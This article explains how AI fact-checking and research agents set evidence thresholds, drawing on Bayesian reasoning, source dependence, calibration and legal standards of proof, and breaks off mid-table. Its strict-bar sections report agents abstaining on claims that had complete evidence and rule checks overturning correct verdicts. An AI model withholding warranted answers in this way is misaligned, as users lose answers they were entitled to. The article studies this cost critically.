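# Evidentiary thresholds for AI fact-checking and research agents

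## What a fact-checking agent has to decide

An evidentiary threshold is the strength of evidence at which a fact-checker stops treating a claim as unresolved and calls it true or false. Courts and newsrooms have such thresholds, though reporters seldom write theirs down. AI systems now need them too. A fact-checking agent is an AI system that searches for evidence on a claim and returns a verdict. A research agent does the same while writing a report, where the verdict may be just the choice between writing "the minister ordered the payment" and "the minister allegedly ordered the payment".

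Cases are hard when the evidence favors one answer but doesn't settle the question. In a hypothetical example, a scan of a handwritten letter bearing the name of a country's finance minister appears online. The letter orders the treasury to pay a private company. A newspaper writes that the letter "appears" genuine. A handwriting examiner compares it with samples of the minister's writing and concludes that the minister "probably" wrote it. Nobody has produced the original. Someone now asks an agent whether the minister ordered the payment.

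### From a text to a verdict

The agent first splits the matter into claims small enough to check one at a time. *FineVerify* (2026), a method for checking the answers of search agents, includes a definition of such a claim: it expresses exactly one requirement, outside evidence can show it to be true or false, and a reader can tell what it refers to without the neighbouring claims. The letter yields four:

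1. A scan of the letter appeared online.
2. The newspaper reported that the letter appears genuine.
3. The minister wrote the letter.
4. The minister ordered the payment.

The next step is to search for evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical design as a two-stage pipeline in which one component fetches the most relevant documents and another predicts the verdict from them. Newer agents choose what to look at as they go. The agent trained in *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has a search engine and a page reader. After each result, it decides whether to search again, open a page or stop, with at most 30 tool calls per claim.

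Some fact-checking agents don't search for evidence on every claim. The agent in *EAVer* (2026), which checks long answers, marks each claim as high, medium or low confidence, and searches only when a group of related claims includes one marked medium or low. A claim can therefore receive a verdict without any outside evidence, which makes the choice of when to search an easily overlooked decision about thresholds.

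The agent then selects passages and judges them. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that sends at most eight passages to a "judge", a call to a language model that reads the claim and the passages and returns a verdict. A program then checks the reply. It keeps a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge marked at least one passage as evidence for that verdict with a confidence of 0.6 or more; otherwise it changes the verdict to "not enough information". The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) instead checks each piece of evidence against the original source first, then checks whether the verified pieces suffice for a verdict.

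Much of the error in these systems comes from the search. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the documents the systems had found with evidence chosen by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) gave agents written procedures from the fact-checking handbook of the news agency AFP, and accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.8 points, with most of the gain coming from better searching. A threshold can't make up for a search that missed the decisive document, but it does determine whether the agent then stays silent or guesses.

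### The four verdicts

Early datasets for automated fact-checking had three labels: supported, refuted and not enough evidence. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, added a fourth label, conflicting evidence. It covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by omission, such as a boast of never having lost an election from someone who has only run unopposed. Wang and colleagues use the same four labels but limit the fourth to claims with credible evidence on both sides and no sufficient basis to resolve the conflict. They also state that "not enough information" does not imply that the claim is false.

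In practice people blur that last distinction. Many fact-checking organisations mark a claim false when they find nothing to support it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues told their annotators to choose "not enough evidence" in such cases, unless the lack of evidence itself suggested that the claim was false. "Shakira is Canadian" counts as refuted because there is plenty of information about her and none of it suggests she is Canadian. The claim that Kenya's Covid curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence counts as unresolved because, although nobody found an earlier one, a record of it might never have reached the internet. The verdict depends on whether the missing evidence would have turned up if it existed. For the minister's payment it probably would not, since treasuries do not publish every order they receive.

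### One body of evidence, several answers

The agent can immediately label the first two claims about the letter "supported" because the web page and the newspaper article are themselves the proof. The word "appears" doesn't weaken the second claim, which is only about what the newspaper wrote. The same evidence doesn't settle the third and fourth claims.

This makes it possible for an agent to be correct but unhelpful. If asked whether the minister ordered the payment, it can answer that a newspaper reported on a letter. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn annotators about a similar substitution. One annotator had turned a claim about Nigeria's capital expenditure into the claim that a vice-presidential candidate, Peter Obi, had stated the figures. In their guidelines, they change it back because the fact-checkers had investigated the expenditure, not whether Obi had talked about it.

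Either of the third and fourth claims can also be true without the other. A document is authentic if it is what it purports to be, but its contents can still be false. The minister may have drafted the letter and never sent it. Or a forger may have invented a letter about a payment that the minister did order, by telephone. Suppose the evidence makes it 0.7 probable that the minister wrote the letter, and 0.6 probable that a letter the minister wrote went out as an order. The probability that the minister wrote the letter and it went out as an order is then only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, although each step is more likely than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* uses the same two figures for a negligence claim in which the plaintiff proves each element, yet the claim as a whole is probably not true.

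Another reason to split a claim into parts is that a single label can hide which parts are supported. Under the AVeriTeC guidelines, a claim with one supported part and one part lacking evidence is labelled "not enough evidence" overall, and a single refuted part can make the whole claim refuted. "A newspaper reported on a letter that the minister wrote" would be labelled "not enough evidence" if the agent could confirm the newspaper's report but not who wrote the letter.

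### Weight, threshold and prior odds

The weight of a piece of evidence is how far it should change a belief, and the threshold is how far the belief must change before the agent commits to a verdict. Two people can fully agree about the weight of the examiner's opinion and still disagree about the verdict, because one of them wants stronger evidence before accusing a minister.

Weight has a standard arithmetic, Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

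posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example in which the defendant's blood matches blood found at a crime scene. The person who left the blood would certainly match, and an unrelated person would match 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. If the prior probability that the defendant left the blood was 1%, the prior odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

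Someone who hears "only 5% of innocent people would match" and concludes that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source has implicitly started from even odds. The examiner's "probably" is easy to misread in the same way. It reflects how well the handwriting fits, but the posterior also depends on how often leaked ministerial letters turn out to be forgeries, which a handwriting comparison can't establish.

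A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A claim can have a probability of 0.5 because nobody has looked for evidence, or because a long search found equally good evidence on each side. The system in *ToE* (2026) therefore computes two scores, one for how probable the claim is and one for how strongly the evidence so far supports that judgement. When the second score is too low, the system breaks the claim into smaller ones and searches again.

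### When two reports are really one

An agent with two pieces of evidence can multiply by both likelihood ratios only if the pieces are independent, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. The newspaper and the examiner may not be independent. If the reporter wrote "appears" because he or she had read the examiner's opinion, the newspaper is repeating that opinion, and multiplying by both ratios counts it twice.

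Courts have done serious harm by assuming that events were independent when they could have shared a cause. At the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, a paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. The jury convicted her of murder, and an appeal court eventually reversed the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that squaring the figure assumes the deaths were independent, but a genetic or environmental cause could have predisposed both children to sudden death.

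Dependence between sources comes in degrees. Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds the case of two newspapers that rely on one wire service report, which are stronger evidence than two copies of one paper but weaker than two independent stories. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave language models reports that were each right 65% of the time and told them exactly how the reports depended on one another. Three agreeing reports count as 1.7 independent reports when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, as 1.27 when it is 0.6, and as one when they are copies. Starting from even odds, three independent reports would raise the probability that a claim is true to about 86%, while three copies would raise it only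 to 65%.

Two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, matched the intermediate values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model running with its reasoning mode off, gave three pure copies a combined weight of about 2.9, nearly full credit for each. An instruction to count each source once helped Haiku with the copies, but it made Opus and Sol worse when reports with the same source label were actually independent, because they then discarded good evidence.

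A working agent is not told which of its sources depend on one another, though, and copies are common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a copy detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They then gave models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when it saw one report and 90% when it saw three identical reprints under different outlets' names. When a note said that all three were reprints of one wire story, phi4 still accepted 82%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none. These models are old or small, and a current frontier agent would probably do better with such a note. Without one, it would still have to discover the common source itself, which may be hard if the copies have been reworded. When phi4 reworded 200 articles,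 the detector linked none of them to their originals. Adding more agents does not solve the problem either, because three agents that share a model family or a document collection may supply much less independent information than their three messages suggest (*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Calibration

In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues studied, the 0.6 threshold applies to a number that the language model writes down, not to a probability calculated by Bayes' rule. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) likewise returns a confidence figure with its verdict. How well a threshold on such a number works depends on calibration, which is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated agent gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. If only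 60% of an agent's 80%-confidence verdicts are correct, a threshold of 0.8 is in effect a threshold of 0.6.

A fact-checking agent can be perfectly calibrated without any skill at telling which claims are false. In the AVeriTeC test set, 62% of the claims are labeled "refuted", so an agent that called every claim refuted with 62% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on that set.

### Two ways to be wrong

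An agent can err by asserting a false claim or by withholding a true one. Raising the threshold generally reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. If the minister's letter is a forgery, an agent with a low threshold would slander the minister, but if the letter is genuine, an agent with a high threshold would leave a real payment order marked "unresolved".

Pavlíček and colleagues found that one small model, with 9 billion parameters, made both mistakes. They first ran it on small stores that held only the annotated evidence. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and for 33 of these the judge had the complete reference evidence. The judge itself abstained in 15 of those 33 cases, and the checking program overrode a definite verdict in the other 18. The most damaging check looked for words such as "said" or "declared" and tested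 whether the passages established who had made the statement. It withheld ten verdicts across the whole run, seven of them correct.

When the same model could search all of Wikipedia, it made 51 errors on the Wikipedia claims whose right answer was "not enough information", and 48 of them were verdicts of supported or refuted. Its threshold had not changed, but it now had more pages on roughly the right subject, and it treated them as proof. A threshold that looks too cautious on one collection of evidence can therefore be too lax on another, so setting one from a single test would be rash.

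There are three main views on how much evidence a fact-checking agent should require before it reaches a verdict. The first is that it should hold every claim to the same strict standard and leave unresolved any that fall short. The second is that the standard should depend on how serious a mistake would be, much as courts require more proof to convict a defendant than to award damages. The third is that the agent should present the evidence, say how strong it is, and leave the verdict to the reader.

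## The case for one strict bar on every claim

On the strict view, an agent may call a claim "supported" only when passages it can cite establish the whole claim, and "refuted" only when they establish that the claim is false. It must label every other claim "not enough evidence", whether it found nothing or found a handwriting examiner who thinks the claim is probably true. The same bar applies to every claim, whether it concerns a minister's payment order or a film's genre.

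The agent would support only the first two claims about the minister's letter and leave open who wrote it and whether the minister ordered the payment. A research agent would write only that a newspaper had reported on a letter.

The best argument for one strict bar is that readers usually stop looking once they see "supported", so a wrong "supported" tends to survive and other people build on it. Readers who see "not enough evidence" know that there is still work to do. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang et al., 2026) raises the same concern about science, where researchers and automated research systems can carry an unnoticed error into later work.

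A strict bar is also easy to audit. Anyone who doubts a verdict can open the cited passage and check whether it proves the claim. If the bar varied from claim to claim, they would also have to check the agent's estimate of the stakes. A strict bar is also hard to weaken through argument or repetition. A language model can usually produce some reason to treat a case as an exception, and people who want a claim believed can supply as many reports as it takes. Under a strict bar, even ten articles saying that a letter "appears" genuine don't establish who wrote it.

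Most of the practical trouble with strict systems comes from the word "establish".

### From FEVER to the systems of 2026

FEVER, a dataset that James Thorne and colleagues released in 2018, shows the strict bar in its easiest setting. Annotators altered sentences from Wikipedia to make claims, then labelled each claim supported, refuted or not enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that settle the claim. If settling it takes two sentences, a system must find both. "Not enough information" means only that FEVER's fixed copy of Wikipedia, which has 5.4 million pages, doesn't settle the claim. A later version, FEVER 2.0, added claims designed to make systems fail.

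AVeriTeC moved to real claims and evidence from the web. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, counted a claim as verified only if the verdict was correct and the evidence met a quality threshold. The best of the 21 competition entries scored 63%. The threshold was based on how closely the evidence matched the annotators' wording, so a system that proved a claim from a different source could still fail.

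The 2025 competition allowed only open models and gave them less than a minute per claim. It also used a language model to assess the evidence instead of matching words, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), which describes one entry. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner scored 33.17%. Much of the drop probably came from changing the evidence bar, since the same system scored 53.6% when Usmanova and colleagues ran it under the older scoring.

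### Three ways to write the rule

By 2026 some developers had put the bar inside the system. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, a program checks the judge's reply against a 0.6 confidence threshold and other rules. It accepts "supported" only if the judge reports that the passages cover everything the claim asserts. If the judge marks passages both for and against the claim, the program accepts only "conflicting evidence", and it accepts that verdict in no other case. A reply that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information". Apart from the check on who said what, which takes a second call to the model, the program applies these rules only to the judge's reply, without checking the evidence.

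*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) deals with posts on X that have attracted contradictory Community Notes, the corrections that users write and rate. A language model gives each piece of evidence a stance and scores it from 0 to 1 on four criteria: how directly it addresses the claim, whether it concerns the same people, dates and figures, how trustworthy its channel is, and how much factual content it has. Text that only reports that a claim exists scores low on content. The average of the four scores is the item's quality. A program adds up the quality scores on each side, and the side with the larger total wins. A tie goes to "refute".

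If the outcome is "supported", CoVer also checks whether the supporting items prove the claim directly and independently. It rejects support that only quotes a rumour, repeats a headline or concerns a different person or time. An article that merely repeats what someone said about the minister's letter should fail. CoVer is less strict when it adds up the evidence, though. Repetition can still decide the outcome, because two refuting notes of quality 0.5 outweigh one supporting record of quality 0.9.

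FactReview checks the claims in research papers. Depending on the claim, it may search for earlier work, redo a derivation, inspect the code or run it. Suppose that *m* checks apply to a claim and *n* of them find sufficient supporting evidence. A "gate" then decides whether the claim can count as supported:

- lenient: *n* ≥ 1
- moderate: *n* ≥ 2*m*/3, rounded up
- strict: *n* = *m*

With four checks, the three gates require one, three and four successes. With a single check, all three require one success, so even the strict gate is only as demanding as its list of checks. When Yue and colleagues removed the check on experimental design, the share of flawed or questionable claims that FactReview wrongly supported rose from 6.8% to 12.7%.

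### What the rules cost

Pavlíček and colleagues used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. A single model with 9 billion parameters judged them. In the control condition, which used the small stores of annotated evidence, the system abstained in 33 cases despite having complete evidence for a definite answer. The rules caused 18 of those abstentions.

The rules did about as much good as harm on the Wikipedia claims. On AVeriTeC, they cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than a program would get by answering "refuted" every time. Verdicts on real-world claims more often depend on an inference from the evidence, and the rules handle inference badly.

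Some rules did much more harm than others. The conflict rule overturned five verdicts, all of them wrong. The check on who said what, which looks for reporting verbs, did most of the damage. It blocked a correct verdict on the claim that 35% of Nigeria's revenue "goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb. When the system had to search the full collections, the rules overturned 37 verdicts, 20 of which had been correct, and only six of the changes produced a right answer.

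The team gave ten models acting as judges identical evidence, and each left between 17 and 82 of the 215 definite claims open. The rules caused only 85 of the 476 abstentions, and the rest were the models' own verdicts. The net effect of the rules ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of fifteen. The largest loss came from a model that often called a claim supported while reporting that the evidence covered only part of it.

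In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave model judges fixed evidence on 300 AVeriTeC claims. The larger judges left many more claims undecided, and the verdicts they did give were no more accurate. A judge with 9 billion parameters got 186 claims right, while a model from the same family three times its size got only 156.

I would not lean too heavily on the six-point loss, which is only six claims.

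All thirteen comparable setups lost six to nine correct verdicts, but they were tested on the same hundred claims, which the team had also used while developing the system. A second run on identical inputs changed 20 of the 293 verdicts. Nobody checked whether the evidence for the ten judges was complete, so some of their abstentions may have been right. The judges were all modest-sized open models, and a frontier model might fill in the form more reliably.

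### When "unproved" becomes "refuted"

A strict bar needs a separate label for claims that fall short of it, and CoVer doesn't have one. After one side wins, a model call decides whether the winning evidence entails the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The program then turns both "contradicts" and "insufficient" into "refuted". Zhang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that, under the Community Notes labels they want to predict, neither outcome suggests that the post is supported. That is reasonable for predicting how users will treat a post, but a fact-checker that applied the same rule to the minister's letter would treat a lack of proof that the minister wrote it as grounds for announcing that he or she didn't.

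Among disputed posts, CoVer recognised 97.6% of the refuted ones but only 31.4% of the supported ones. Its accuracy of 86.0% was the highest in the main comparison, but 81.5% of the posts in the collection are refuted, so a system that labelled every post refuted would do nearly as well. The sample also seems to have been small, since the percentages are exactly what 200 posts would give if CoVer recognised 11 of 35 supported posts and 161 of 165 refuted ones. Confact, a rival system that accounts for source credibility, recognised 65.7% of the supported posts, with an overall accuracy of 82.8%.

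When Zhang and colleagues removed the check for quoted rumours, CoVer recognised slightly fewer supported posts, 28.6%, so the check doesn't explain the low figure. The labels may be part of the problem. A post counts as supported if most of its notes call it not misleading and users rated the notes against it unhelpful. In a third of the disagreements that two researchers read closely, the note defending the post argued only that the post needed no correction, for example because it was satire or opinion. A strict system is right not to call a joke proved, but it shouldn't label the joke refuted either.

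### Claims without a definite answer

A strict agent has to recognise when the evidence falls short, and most systems have been bad at this. Pavlíček and colleagues, citing the organisers' report, write that every entry in the second AVeriTeC competition scored 0.1 or lower on claims labelled "not enough evidence" and on those labelled "conflicting evidence".

Later results for the same systems are only slightly better. Usmanova and colleagues measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of claims in a class that a system finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. The official competition score also requires adequate evidence, so the figures may not be directly comparable.

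| System | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU, the 2025 winner | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| SANCTUARY, the runner-up | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Simple word-based classifier that sees only the claim | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Random guessing | 0.13 | 0.14 |

A classifier that saw no evidence was better than either leading system at picking out the claims that lacked evidence.

Stronger models probably do better. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the annotators' evidence for 63 AVeriTeC claims, and it reached 87.3% accuracy and an average F1 of 0.71 across the labels. If the sample included all four labels, the model's average F1 on the two difficult ones was at least 0.42, because it could have scored no higher than 1 on each of the others. But it also got 81.0% accuracy with no evidence, so it may have remembered some of the published fact-checks. With passages from a simple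 keyword search, its accuracy fell to 38.1%.

Some of the benchmark labels are unreliable. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 errors from four datasets, and both models attributed 38% to a wrong or debatable label, though they agreed with each other only moderately. The line between "refuted" and "not enough information", which a strict bar depends on, was blurred in all four datasets. Usmanova and colleagues advise treating gaps below about five points as possible noise, and the six-point loss on AVeriTeC is only just larger than that.

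### Is the bar at fault, or the rules?

Defenders of a strict bar can reply that bad rules don't show the bar itself is wrong. A program that mistakes a noun for a verb can be fixed without accepting weaker evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues partly agree. They accept that the verb list can fairly be called a defect, and they don't recommend removing the checks.

Their breakdown of the 33 abstentions with complete evidence allows a rough test of this reply. The last column below is a judgement about each group. The finer groups are tentative because Claude proposed them and no person independently validated them.

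| Why the claim stayed open | Claims | Fixable without lowering the bar? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's reasoning and its verdict field disagreed | 5 | Yes |
| The verdict was right, but no single passage had the required rating | 3 | Yes |
| The check on who said what blocked the verdict | 8 | Yes for two, doubtful for the rest |
| The judge declared a conflict without passages on both sides | 2 | Unclear |
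| The judge would not infer falsity from a different stated property | 5 | The label may be wrong |
| The judge found an unusual paraphrase ambiguous | 2 | Yes |
| The judge did not accept a dubious origin as refutation | 4 | No |
| The judge did not take an arithmetic or evaluative step | 4 | Mostly |

About half of the abstentions look fixable. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that this was false but wrote "supported" in the verdict field, so the program had to abstain. Taking the verdict from the passage ratings instead would have given the right answer in all five such cases. Dividing two published numbers to check a percentage should also count as proof.

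The strict judge's verdict is defensible in some of the other cases. For example, when a passage called *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* science fiction, the judge did not conclude that the film wasn't horror. A film can be both, so the benchmark's "refuted" label seems premature.

The claims from satirical or fabricated news sites are harder for defenders of a single strict bar. Human fact-checkers treat evidence of a story's origin as enough to call it false, but that evidence doesn't prove the event never happened. An agent that requires such proof will leave many invented stories "unresolved", because nobody publishes a record of an event that didn't occur. If it instead accepts a story's origin as refutation, it is relying on a probable inference, and it then needs a standard for which probable inferences are good enough.

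The problem persists even with better-designed procedures. In their study of fixed evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a "Tribunal", in which models propose quotations for and against a claim, a program checks that each quotation is real, and an auditor judges the quotation without knowing which side proposed it. The Tribunal abstained on almost half the claims and was right on only 77% to 81% of the rest. Some of those errors may be due to bad labels, but checking that a quotation exists is much easier than checking that it proves the claim.

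FactReview shows the effect of a higher bar most clearly, because only the gate changes. Moving from the lenient to the moderate gate cut the share of sound claims supported from 84.7% to 77.6%, and the share of flawed or questionable claims supported from 10.4% to 6.8%. The test set has 4,033 sound claims and 3,050 flawed or questionable ones, so the moderate gate withheld support from about 286 more sound claims and about 110 more flawed or questionable ones. The strict gate lowers both shares further. Yue and colleagues chose the moderate gate for their main results.

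In one test, a language model applied the rules instead of a program. Given the same evidence and the complete rules, the model supported about 133 more sound claims than the program, but also about 171 more bad ones. That is a far worse trade than choosing the lenient gate, and it is good evidence that it is hard to argue a bad claim past a fixed rule.

This argument supports a written bar of any height, enforced by a program, but it doesn't show that the bar should be equally high for every claim. At the moderate gate, FactReview lost about 2.6 sound claims for each bad one it stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a false "supported" verdict does, and wrongly confirming an accusation against a minister does more harm than wrongly confirming a film's genre.

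## The case for setting the bar by the cost of error, as courts do

On the second view, the trade FactReview makes at its moderate gate is worthwhile only if a wrong "supported" does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a missing one. Courts already set standards of proof partly by the harm each kind of mistake does, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether this reasoning is sound.

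### Three standards of proof

American courts mostly use three standards of proof, and the U.S. Supreme Court explained the purpose of each in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). The lowest, "preponderance of the evidence", requires that a fact be more likely than not. English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. It governs ordinary disputes over money, where the two sides share the risk of error about equally. The highest, "proof beyond a reasonable doubt", protects people accused of crimes by putting almost all of that risk on society. In *In re Winship* (1970), the Court described it as a main tool for preventing convictions based on factual mistakes.

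"Clear and convincing evidence" is a standard between "preponderance of the evidence" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". Courts have required it before deporting people or taking away their citizenship. Some also require it in civil fraud cases, because a wrong verdict would damage the defendant's reputation as well as cost them money. A fact-checker that accuses a minister puts the minister's reputation at similar risk.

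In Addington v. Texas, a mother had asked a Texas court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Supreme Court considered a preponderance of the evidence too weak a standard because wrongful confinement could harm him far more than a wrongful failure to commit him could harm the state. But it also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, and people who needed treatment would go without it. Similarly, if a fact-checking agent sets a standard that no leaked letter could ever meet, it will leave every leaked letter unresolved, regardless of the evidence.

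None of the three standards has an official number. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, translated the standards into percentages.

| Standard | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

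The judges were attending training conferences, so they were not a random sample. But earlier surveys gave similar average figures for reasonable doubt: 90.3% among the federal judges McCauliff questioned for a 1982 article, and 89% in the sociologist Rita Simon's research around 1970. Individual judges disagreed a lot. About a third of Simon's judges put reasonable doubt at 100%, a third at 90% or 95%, and a third at 80%. Her jurors put it at 79% and preponderance, the civil standard, at 73%, so they saw the two standards as almost the same.

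A standard of proof may work better when stated as a number. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of research on jurors, found that when instructions gave the standard as a probability, verdicts for plaintiffs became rarer as it rose. Purely verbal definitions did not have the intended effect. Language models may respond differently, but a developer who tells an agent to require "strong evidence" should at least test whether those words change its verdicts.

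A threshold is only useful if it is applied to a number that measures how likely a claim is to be right. In a Washington robbery case, the only evidence against a boy was the victim's identification, and she rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. An appeal court overturned the guilty finding, partly because Simon's judges wanted more than 70% or 80%. But the victim had reported how sure she felt, which may differ a lot from the probability that she was right. Developers also treat confidence as that probability when they apply a threshold to a model's stated confidence.

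### The standard and the burden

The standard of proof is how strongly a fact must be shown, and the burden of proof determines which party loses if it isn't shown that strongly. If the evidence in a civil case is exactly balanced, the party with the burden loses, because a 50% probability doesn't meet the standard of "more likely than not". Some legal systems also distinguish this burden, called the burden of persuasion, from the burden of production, which is the duty to present enough evidence to avoid losing by default.

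Courts need a burden of proof because they have to reach a decision. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) explains that a judge may not declare a case unclear and leave it undecided. An AI system would undermine the fairness of the procedure if it decided a case on weak evidence without first recognising that a fact was unproved and applying the burden of proof.

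A fact-checking agent's default label determines who bears the burden of proof. CoVer turns "insufficient" into "refuted", so it puts the burden on whoever posted the claim. A system that defaults to "not enough evidence" puts a burden on both sides, since people who deny the claim have to prove their case too. Developers can therefore set the standard of proof and the burden of proof independently.

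### Serious allegations and improbable ones

English civil courts don't raise the bar for a serious allegation. The leading case is *In re B (Children)* (2008), in which a judge could not decide whether sexual abuse had taken place in a family. Lord Hoffmann said the only civil standard was proof that the fact "more probably occurred than not". Baroness Hale added that the standard doesn't change with the seriousness of the allegation or its consequences. The UK Supreme Court treated the point as settled law in 2009.

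The judges still took into account that some allegations are improbable. Lord Hoffmann thought it common sense to start by assuming that most parents do not abuse their children, although other evidence may quickly dispel it. In Bayesian terms, this assumption belongs in the prior odds. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a paper on tools that predict violent crime, Pollanen (2026) tabulates how strong evidence must be at different prior probabilities. If an event has a prior probability of 10%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 makes it as likely as not. At 1%, the ratio has to be 99. A fixed standard can therefore require very strong evidence for an unusual event.

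Serious accusations are often improbable, but Baroness Hale said that seriousness and improbability have no necessary connection. If money has gone missing from a treasury and only two officials could have taken it, the odds that an accusation against either is true may start close to even, even though the accusation is grave.

An agent may therefore have two reasons to want strong evidence against the minister. Ministers may rarely order payments of this kind, which lowers the prior odds, and a false accusation would do a lot of harm, which raises the bar. If the agent also raised the bar because such payments are rare, it would count their rarity twice. At a prior probability of 10%, moving the bar from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the required likelihood ratio from 9 to 81, and only the harm can justify that increase.

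The English Court of Appeal criticised this kind of explicit reasoning with probabilities in 2018. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) replied that the laws of probability keep fact-finding coherent, but did not claim that good fact-finding requires Bayes' rule.

It would be dangerous for an agent to copy the binary system Lord Hoffmann described in *In re B*, in which a court treats a proved fact as certain and an unproved one as if it never happened. If a court found a 0.7 probability that the minister wrote the letter, it would treat that as settled. A 0.6 probability that the letter went out as an order would then be enough for it to find that the minister ordered the payment, even though the probability of both is only 0.42.

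### Deriving the bar

Suppose a research agent can either assert a claim or leave it out, and the claim has probability *p* of being true. If the agent asserts the claim, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If it leaves the claim out, it misses a truth with probability *p*. Asserting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*) × C(false assertion) < *p* × C(missed truth)

where C is the cost of each mistake. Rearranging gives the bar:

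*p* > C(false assertion) ÷ [C(false assertion) + C(missed truth)]

If asserting a false claim is as bad as withholding a true one, the bar is a probability of 0.5. If it is three times as bad, the bar is 0.75, and if nine times, 0.9. The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this kind of reasoning to trials in 1968, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and it still has defenders. Günther (2026) argues in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that judges should minimise the expected cost of injustice, and derives a threshold for finding a defendant guilty.

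The formula can also convert a threshold into the relative harm of the two errors it implies. The averages in the survey of judges imply that judges regard a mistaken finding as about 1.2 times as bad as a mistaken refusal under preponderance, 2.8 times as bad under clear and convincing evidence, and 9.1 times as bad in criminal cases.

The bar depends only on the ratio of the harm from accepting a false claim to the harm from rejecting a true one, so a claim's importance is not in itself a reason to raise it. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, observes that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor does not change which side is greater. A forged letter about a billion-dollar payment would do the minister more damage than one about a thousand-dollar payment, but if the letter is genuine, the public also loses more when the agent ignores it. Someone who wants a higher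 bar for the larger payment has to argue that the harm to the minister grows faster than the harm to the public.

The bar alone also does not determine how many errors of each kind an agent will make. Suppose an agent with a bar of 0.9 examines 900 claims that are each 95% likely to be true and 100 that are each 50% likely to be true. It can expect to assert 45 false claims and withhold 50 true ones, a ratio of nearly one to one. A different mix of claims would give a different result with the same bar.

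A bar that varies is harder to audit, but courts largely avoid this problem by assigning whole classes of case to a standard in advance. Clermont notes in *Procedure's Magical Number Three* that the standards have settled into three, though they might have formed a continuum. A developer could publish a short list of claim types with a fixed bar for each. An auditor would then only have to check that the agent had put the claim in the right class, although people would still argue about borderline cases.

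### Adding "unresolved"

Most fact-checking agents have a third option, which is to abstain. Let *a* be the cost of abstaining. Calling the claim supported has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false assertion), and calling it refuted has an expected cost of *p* × C(false denial). Comparing each with *a* gives two bars:

- assert if *p* > 1 − *a* ÷ C(false assertion)
- deny if *p* < *a* ÷ C(false denial)

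Suppose abstaining carries a loss of 1, a false assertion 10 and a false denial 5. The agent should assert a claim if its probability of being true is above 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, deny it if the probability is below 1/5 = 0.2, and otherwise leave it unresolved. The expected losses for the minister's letter are as follows.

| Claim | Probability | Assert | Deny | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
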